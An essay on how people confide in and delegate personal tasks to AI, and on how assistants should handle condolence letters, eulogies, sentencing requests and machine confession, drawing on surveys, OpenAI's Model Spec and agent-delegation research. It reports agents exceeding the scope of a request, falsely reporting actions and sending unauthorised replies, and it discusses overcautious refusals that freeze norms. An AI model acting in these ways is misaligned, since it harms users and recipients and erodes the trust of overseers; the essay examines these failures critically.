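People were willing to confide in machines long before machines could respond well. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA confided in it in the 1960s, though few people had access to such a program then. In 2023, Jackson and colleagues listed psychotherapy among the occupations that had once seemed immune to automation, and expected machines to do more of it in the coming years.

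By 2026 confiding in a machine had become common, especially among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries by the organisation Young Life. More than a third of respondents had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

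Adults do this too, though the headline figures can exaggerate how many. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), based on an American survey in May, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but people could qualify just by using a chatbot to entertain themselves. Of this group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. That is only about one in ten adult internet users, though still millions of people.

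Many of the people who use AI in these ways have reservations about it. One person in the American survey, asked to describe their relationship with AI, replied, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me." Most of the companion users expected AI to increase social isolation and loneliness. 59% would rather talk with friends or family and 11% with AI, while 27% valued both about equally.

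People also distinguish between kinds of confiding in AI. Eriksson and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis at 4.25 out of 7 on average, just above the midpoint. They rated relying on an AI psychologist as one's main source of mental health support at only 3.14. The AI psychologist also had a lower experience score, 1.57 compared with 2.13 for crisis support. Similarly, the Illinois law against AI therapy does not stop people from telling ChatGPT about a bad day.

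Some people hide their use of AI companions. About one in seven young adults in committed relationships chats with an AI romantic companion, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. More than half of them keep this wholly or partly secret from their partner, and 69% consider it important that the partner never learns the full extent. They may fear disapproval, or they may themselves disapprove of what they are doing. Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which many young people rejected the term "AI companion" because of its stigma and much preferred "AI character". Surveys that ask about "AI companions" may therefore miss some of the people who talk to such systems.

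Wide use and strong objection can coexist, partly because they often come from different people and partly because a person can do something they disapprove of. Both also vary by country. In the Gallup survey, almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of Poles with AI friends.

Behaviour has clearly changed since the 1960s, but it is harder to say whether opinions have. For decades most people had no machine worth confiding in, so we can infer little from their behaviour then about what they would have thought of a modern chatbot.

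### How a system's behaviour becomes evidence of a norm

If AI systems learn what people accept partly from what people do, they can end up learning from their own influence. The process has four steps:

1. Developers train a model on what people have written and done, which includes evidence of what they consider appropriate.
2. The model gives advice and acts for its users in line with that evidence.
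3. Its users adopt some of the advice and let some of the actions stand, so their behaviour changes.
4. Developers train the next model on records of the changed behaviour, and it treats them as evidence of what people consider appropriate.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, describe a loop of this kind and distinguish it from the better-known problem of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose information about the original human data. Developers can reduce model collapse by removing machine-written text from the training data, but this doesn't break the loop, because people who have taken a chatbot's advice may write and act differently even without its help.

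The evidence of what people will hand to machines can change a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people each have to send a letter of condolence. Twenty would ask for a machine's draft, twenty would refuse any draft, and the other sixty would go along with whatever their assistant does first. The number of people using a draft would then be 20 if assistants wait to be asked and 80 if they start by offering one.

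| | Assistant waits to be asked | Assistant offers a draft first |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 who want a draft | 20 use one | 20 use one |
| The 60 who go along | 0 use one | 60 use one |
| The 20 who refuse | 0 use one | 0 use one |
| Letters drafted by a machine | 20 | 80 |

Both sets of records describe the same people with the same opinions, but a model trained on the first would predict that most people write their own condolence letters, and one trained on the second would predict that most don't. If the second model then offers drafts more insistently, some of the twenty who refused may start to feel old-fashioned.

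Other people's reactions would normally provide some correction, but recipients rarely notice that a machine wrote a message, and partners can't react to AI companions that are kept secret from them. As a result, the records contain plenty of use and very little disapproval.

The loop has more influence if many people use the same system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect people's decisions to become most alike where a few models dominate, the models give similar advice and people have little access to other expertise. Personalised systems, or users who distrust the advice, would weaken the effect. They also point out that AI advice might sometimes increase variety by giving people information they could not otherwise get.

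The evidence covers only parts of the loop, and nobody has yet followed it all the way from changed behaviour to the next model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that vocabulary associated with language models has spread into academic writing and podcasts, so the models do affect how people express themselves. They also cite experiments in which AI improved the quality or novelty of individual people's work but made different people's work more similar.

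It is also unclear how often people let AI decide for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "AI delegation" to mean adopting AI's recommendation or framing in a decision that matters, with little checking, comparison or thought. This is narrower than handing over a task. Most existing studies measure what people intend to do or say they have done, and they concede that this does not show such delegation is widespread. They propose testing whether people adopt AI's recommendation even when it conflicts with their own earlier view or an expert's advice.

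### Wearing a limit away and freezing it

The loop can fail by gradually removing a limit that nobody decided to give up, or by preserving one that people would otherwise have dropped.

The two-week break from AI suggests how the first might happen. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, not for company. During the break, they asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to AI. Presumably few had ever decided to stop asking friends for help. They had just found it easier to ask ChatGPT each time, and saw less of other people as a result.

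A limit on machine work could disappear in the same way. Each person who accepts a machine-drafted condolence letter saves half an hour and may reasonably think that one letter makes no difference. After some years, hardly anyone expects a friend to write personally, even if most people would have preferred to keep the custom. By contrast, doctors discussed kidney exchange openly, and Congress voted to approve it.

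AI systems can freeze a limit in place by keeping people from experiences that might change their minds. Suppose a company reads a 2025 survey in which people object to AI helping with eulogies, and programs its assistant to refuse. Users never hear a good eulogy written with its help, so they have no reason to reconsider, and the next survey seems to confirm the rule. Eriksson and colleagues similarly expect unpopular uses of AI to face "compounding barriers". Life insurance might never have become respectable if a single system had handled every application and applied the moral views of its early critics.

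A system that overestimates how many people object can also keep a limit in place that most people don't support. Hild and Schmidhäuser's respondents overestimated how many people object to disputed transactions. When laws differ between countries, people can at least see how a practice works out elsewhere. An assistant that refused the same task in every country would remove that comparison.

Usage records alone can't show whether a limit has moved or stayed because people want it that way or because of the assistant. If 80 of the 100 letters in the example were machine-written, people may have stopped caring who writes them, or 60 of the senders may have accepted what was on the screen. To find out more, researchers could randomly vary which option the assistant offers first, then tell senders and recipients how the letters were written and ask which arrangement they would choose. If most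 letters were machine-written but most people wanted friends to write their own, the assistant would be weakening the limit. It would be keeping the limit in place if it refused to write the letters and most people said they wouldn't mind if it did.

AI would have influenced their answers, because many of the people answering have by now taken advice from a chatbot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt that there is still a human baseline unaffected by AI to compare those answers with. Repeating the survey among people who seldom use AI would help a little, but those people may avoid AI because they already object to it.

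## What should an AI system do when asked to cross such a limit?

An AI system has options besides always complying and always refusing, and the best one depends on the task and the people involved. Drafting every letter of condolence may erode the custom of writing them personally, while always refusing may preserve a custom people would have dropped.

### From doing the task to declining it

Suppose a man missed his sister's wedding and asks an AI system for a letter of apology. The system could respond in seven ways, which run roughly from the least restrictive to the most:

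1. It writes the letter.
2. It asks what he regrets and helps him put it into words, so that he remains the author.
3. It writes the letter but mentions that his sister may mind if she learns how he produced it.
4. Before writing anything, it asks whether he would rather write this one himself.
5. It writes the letter only if he agrees to tell her that a machine helped.
6. It prepares notes and examples but leaves the letter itself to him.
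7. It declines, and tells him so.

For this letter, the system should probably start by asking him what he regrets. His answer is evidence of remorse, which a ready-made letter lacks, and the system can still fix his sentences. If he still wants a finished letter, the system should mention once how his sister is likely to react, then write the letter.

### What decides between the responses

An AI system should stay within the law and be honest, whatever a user asks for. In Illinois, which bans AI therapy, a company should not offer its chatbot as a therapist, even if a client wants one. But a system shouldn't apply the ban more broadly than the law does, for example by refusing to listen to somebody who has had a bad day.

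Drafting a letter doesn't deceive anyone by itself. But suppose the man's agent also handles his email, and his sister writes back to ask whether he wrote the letter himself. If the agent answers yes in his name, it lies to her, so it should leave that question for him to answer.

A system should insist on disclosure when the reader relies on a person having done the work, as when a teacher vouches for a student in a reference. For most personal letters, insisting would achieve little, because the sender can delete the disclosure and the system can't check.

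Within these bounds, the system's response should depend largely on who objects. If the user has said she wants to write to her brother herself, the system should respect that until she changes her mind. If the recipient is likely to object, the system should usually tell the user before she decides. If a church or a court governs the practice, its rules apply to its own members or judges. Onlookers have the weakest claim. Their disapproval may be a reason to look for a wrong the user has missed, but it doesn't entitle them to block someone else's letter.

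The system should also consider whether anyone can undo the act. A bad draft wastes a minute, but nobody can make the sister forget a letter she has read. An agent can therefore be free to draft the letter and still need permission to send it.

Finally, passing a task to a person helps only if a suitable person is available. Telling a depressed man to see a therapist is nearly useless where there isn't one.

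### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as guidance for situations that instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a task affects and following relevant social and professional norms.

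*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would harm other people more than social norms allow. If doing a task for the user would conflict with their wish to learn a skill, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between having the work done and doing it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

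In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT should ask whether he means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding, because placing the order would ignore his earlier request and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. The same approach would suit someone who has resolved to write his own letters and then, late one night, asks for a draft.

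KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another example, an agent that pays its user's bills automatically. When a supplier's bank details change, the agent should ask before paying. The user gave permission to pay bills but probably wasn't thinking of this situation.

The Spec also covers requests that a user may later regret, such as sending an angry email, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

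These rules support mentioning a recipient's likely reaction and asking before sending, but they don't settle whether a machine should write the man's apology. The rule on side effects depends on what social norms allow, and many uses of AI have no settled norm. The rules also don't cover whether GPT should tell the sister that it wrote the letter. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The lava cake is a fair illustration, because the user is the only person affected. A harder example would be a user who knows that his sister would hate a machine-written apology and wants one anyway.

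OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so these rules describe how OpenAI wants GPT to behave and do not guarantee that it will.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. A considerate model might think of the sister without needing a rule about apologies. But consideration alone doesn't determine whether the model should write the letter, ask about it or decline, and users may find such a model harder to predict.

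*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for passing tasks between AI agents and people. Reversibility is one of the task characteristics it lists for an agent to consider. In its example, drafting an email is reversible but sending one is not, and irreversible tasks call for stricter controls.

They also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they argue, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. The risk grows when work passes along a chain of agents, because each may forward a questionable request without examining it. They want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction", the ability to recognise when a permitted request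 is ambiguous enough in its context that they should question it or ask a person. For example, an invitation to a funeral among sixty routine messages should cause such friction.

Tomašev and colleagues' framework fits objections of principle less well. It allows delegation only when the system can verify the result. If a result is too subjective to verify, the system should split the task into smaller parts until it can check each one. An agent could check a eulogy's dates, names and length this way, but those checks wouldn't show whether the daughter had spent any time remembering her father. The framework does let an agent assign a step to a human, on the grounds that AI agents may be unreliable or unavailable, or that a field may require human oversight. It doesn't include the reason that matters most to someone who objects on principle, which is that a person ought to do the step even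 if an agent would do it perfectly.

### When an agent should hand a task back

An agent that asks about everything saves its user no work. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a way to choose when to ask. It uses records in which people compared two models' answers to the same request, and works roughly as follows:

1. The system sorts the request into one of 30 types of task and shows the user the type, which the user can correct.
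2. It picks the model that has won most often on that type.
3. If people frequently called the comparison a tie on that type, it takes extra care, for example by asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work.
4. It explains its choice and keeps a record.

Letting users correct the type of task would help with delicate requests. A man whose agent has labelled a message "scheduling" could change the label to "bereavement" before the agent replies. But a tie only shows that people found it hard to choose between two answers. They might easily agree on which of two AI-written eulogies is better and still object to both. To catch such objections, an agent would need to estimate separately how likely someone is to object. Gu's experiments tested how well the types of task predict people's preferences, but not whether users benefit from the questions.

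With such an estimate, the agent could weigh the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that acting without asking would be a mistake, *L* the harm from that mistake and *c* the burden of a question. If asking would prevent the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*. The table uses invented values for *L* and *c* and assumes that a question takes the user 20 seconds.

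| Action | Cost of a mistake | Ask if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 1 minute to find it again | 33% |
| Decline a work meeting | 10 minutes to apologise and rebook | 3.3% |
| Reply to a condolence message | 3 hours' worth of hurt and explanation | 0.2% |

Measuring hurt in hours is crude, but the exact figure hardly matters. Even if the hurt from a mistaken reply to a condolence message counted as only half an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake was above about 1%.

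Research on complaints about AI agents suggests that users care about an agent's conduct as well as its results. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in ways its user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, such as exceeding the scope of a request or falsely reporting an action, and then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The paper also cites a study of "delegation regret", in which users often regretted an agent overstepping its authority even when they rated the final result a success. A user could easily feel this regret about a well-written reply to a condolence message that the agent had no authority to send.

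Most of the Reddit posts came from communities focused on coding or on running language models, so we may learn little from them about personal correspondence. Mittal and colleagues also define a failure by what the user expected, so a machine-written apology that pleases the user but hurts his sister does not count as a failure.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish whoever delegates a task from the people it affects, such as the sister. They argue that those people may never have agreed to it and so need "separate channels for notice, contestation, and remedy". In court, that could mean telling a defendant about the machine and letting him appeal, while a letter may only require that a reply reach the brother and not his agent.

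### A eulogy

A woman has to speak at her father's funeral on Friday. On Wednesday night, she asks an AI system to write a eulogy. No law forbids this, and she can change every word before she delivers the eulogy herself.

The system should write the eulogy. It should first ask her for two or three memories, such as what her father cooked or what he said when she left home. Her answers will improve the speech and lead her to do some of the remembering that a eulogy is meant to prompt. If she says she can't face it tonight, the system should write a short draft from what it has and mark where a memory would fit. It must not invent anecdotes to fill those gaps.

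The system doesn't need to warn her that some people dislike AI-written eulogies, because she has probably thought of that already and a warning would add to a bad week. If she asks whether the mourners would mind, it should answer honestly that some might. She can decide what to tell her brother if he asks who wrote the speech.

### Condolence messages that nobody asked the agent to answer

A man has allowed his agent to handle routine email. His father dies, and 40 condolence messages arrive within two days. The agent could thank everybody in a minute, and nothing in its instructions forbids it.

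The AI system should send nothing. The man's permission covered routine email, and these messages, like a bill with new bank details, are not routine. The people who wrote would assume from a reply that he had read their words, which would be false. The system also can't take back a sent reply, and the man is available to answer himself.

The agent should put the forty messages in a folder and ask him once, at a quiet moment, what he would like to do. Asking about each message separately would be almost as bad as sending replies he didn't want. He might want to answer his family himself, have drafts for his friends, and let the agent send a brief thank-you to his suppliers, or he might want the whole folder left alone for a month. The agent should pick out anything urgent, such as a question from the undertaker, and show it to him straight away.

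If he lets the agent answer the suppliers, the replies should not claim that he was moved by their messages unless he was, and they should not reveal private details. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must keep this out of a draft to her colleagues. By the same principle, the agent should leave the cause of his father's death out of a note to a supplier. The Spec also tells GPT not to turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference, so when his aunt dies two years later, the agent should ask again.

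Suppose an AI agent answers a dozen messages that its user wanted to answer personally, and only then does someone notice the mistake. The agent should stop, tell the user immediately and list who received what. The user can then decide whether to let the replies stand or phone some of the recipients, a choice they would lose if the agent concealed the mistake.

### A judge who asks for a sentence

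A judge gives an AI system the file on a convicted burglar and asks what sentence to impose. She has the authority to sentence him and is willing to delegate part of the work. The defendant, who will serve the sentence, has not agreed to that delegation.

The system should help with everything except the decision. It can set out the legal range, find similar cases with references the judge can check, list what counts for and against the defendant, and point out gaps in the file. It should not produce a finished sentence for her to sign. If she reaches a provisional decision and explains it, the system can tell her whether it departs from similar cases and help her write it up. She should decide first because a figure on the screen could influence her before she has weighed the case.

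The rules of the judge's court may require the system to be more cautious or allow it to do more. Chinese judges must decide for themselves, for example, and a judge in the EU should check that her court has approved the system. If a legislature has authorised a public system to recommend sentences, and defendants know about it and can appeal, the system may recommend a sentence. It should still ask the judge for her own view first.

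The judge may reply that she has 40 files to finish and will sign whatever the system suggests. The system should then decline to suggest a sentence and offer to help her work through the files faster. If she signed a sentence she had never considered, she could not answer the burglar's claim that it is unjust.

A law student working through the same file as an exercise should get a full answer, including a number of years. A general-purpose chatbot usually can't tell the judge from the student, so it will sometimes give a judge an answer intended for a student. A court can prevent some of these mistakes by giving its judges a system configured for their work.

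### A congregation that wants a machine to hear confessions

A Catholic parish and an independent congregation governed by its members each ask a company for a machine that hears confessions. Neither church has a resident minister.

In the Catholic parish, the system should decline to hear sacramental confessions or give absolution. Canon law reserves both for priests, and a parish cannot change that. Parishioners who believed a machine had absolved them would be mistaken about something very important to them. The system can still explain how confession works, and it can help people examine their consciences and find out when a priest will next visit.

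The independent congregation can decide for itself what confession means. Suppose its members believe that God forgives directly and that confessing aloud helps people be honest. They discuss the proposal and vote for it. Many outsiders would dislike the arrangement, but they have no part in it. The system should do as the congregation asks, on some conditions.

Everyone who uses it should know that it is a machine. It should not claim to forgive anyone or to feel sorrow for them. Members need to know who can read the record. A priest may not reveal a confession, but a company may store a transcript that its employees or a court could later obtain, so the safest design keeps no transcript. The congregation should name someone the machine can offer to call if somebody describes abuse or suicidal thoughts. Members who voted against the machine should still be able to confess to a person, perhaps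 an elder or a minister from a nearby town.

A vote taken before anyone has tried the machine is also weak evidence of what the members will think afterwards. Visitors to a temple in Singapore donated less when a robot preached there, and this congregation may find that the machine weakens its members' commitment too. The congregation could try the machine for six months and then vote again.

### Is this paternalistic?

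An adult who asks an AI system to draft an apology to his sister may reasonably resent being asked whether he should write it himself, since he knows her and the system doesn't. He could reasonably object even to a gentle question if the system repeated it every time he wrote to anyone.

OpenAI shares the concern. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) favours making as many rules as possible easy to override, to give users the most freedom and "avoid being paternalistic", and the new version still does.

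Mentioning a likely reaction leaves the decision with the user, and it may tell him something he didn't know. If he still wants the letter, the system should write it as well as it can, without a second warning. A deliberately clumsy draft would be worse than an open refusal, because the system would be overriding his choice without telling him.

A refusal is paternalistic only when it restricts someone for their own good. If a judge asks an AI system to write a burglar's sentence and the system declines, it does so for the burglar's sake. Her freedom to delegate is a poor reason to deprive the burglar of a decision the judge has considered.

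### Does this let the majority's taste decide?

If an AI system refused any task that most people in surveys found repugnant, a majority could prevent millions of strangers from doing harmless things. Its mistakes would be hard to get around, because the same system would refuse everybody.

OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions. If the company trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But following instructions isn't neutral either, because a developer that lets its agents answer condolence messages unless told otherwise has also made a choice for millions of people.

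An AI system can more safely use surveys to decide when to check with the user. If most people would object to an agent declining a funeral invitation, that is a good reason to ask the user first, but not to overrule him once he has answered. Average opinion does not decide the outcome in any of the four cases. The woman gets her eulogy although some people disapprove, and the independent congregation gets its machine although most outsiders would probably object. The system refuses the judge's request for a sentence because the defendant has a claim on her that would hold even if the public approved of machine judges.

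The system can also ask a question that presents both options equally, such as "Shall I draft replies, or would you like to write them yourself?" This requires a choice even from people who would go along with whatever appears first, whereas a finished draft with a large "send" button encourages users to accept it.

### What if communities disagree?

A request to follow social norms is hard to carry out when two groups have opposite norms. Setting one rule for each country would not help much, since people in the same country disagree too.

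Letting the group that governs a practice choose the settings would work better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. One church could therefore set its sermon software to help only with research, while another lets its software write whole drafts. Neither setting should restrict what a church member can ask a general-purpose assistant at home.

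Families rarely have a recognised authority of this kind. Suppose a machine-written eulogy would appal the woman's brother. The system can't decide which of them is right about funerals. She should decide, since she is giving the speech. If she has mentioned her brother's feelings, the system may suggest that she talk to him. But if both of them are signing a death notice, an agent should not publish it until each has approved the text, and the brother may reasonably ask to write it with her.

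### Refusal and concealment

If one system refuses, people can use another, or ask for "a speech about a retired plumber" and add the word "funeral" later. When something people want is banned, they often keep doing it in secret, and AI-written messages are easier to hide than most banned things because recipients seldom detect them. People who have been refused are also less likely to tell their family how they wrote a letter.

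A company could test how much refusal increases concealment by randomly assigning users who ask for a personal letter to one of three assistants. The first would refuse, the second would ask for the user's own words first, and the third would simply write the letter. A week later, the company could ask users how they finished the letter and whether they told the recipient. If more users of the refusing assistant had used another tool without telling the recipient, the refusals would have protected few recipients.

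Until somebody runs such a test, the possibility of concealment is a good reason to refuse rarely and to help in ways people are willing to admit. For example, a brother can comfortably tell his sister that he used AI to sort out his thoughts for a letter to her. She might still mind, but the regret he expressed in it would be his own.

The risk that the judge might secretly use another chatbot is a weaker argument for choosing the sentence for her. One system's refusal won't stop her from doing that, but if every system complied, a judge who wanted to avoid deciding would find it even easier. Her court can do more to prevent this by giving her enough time for each file, recording which tools she uses and requiring her to explain in open court why she chose four years.
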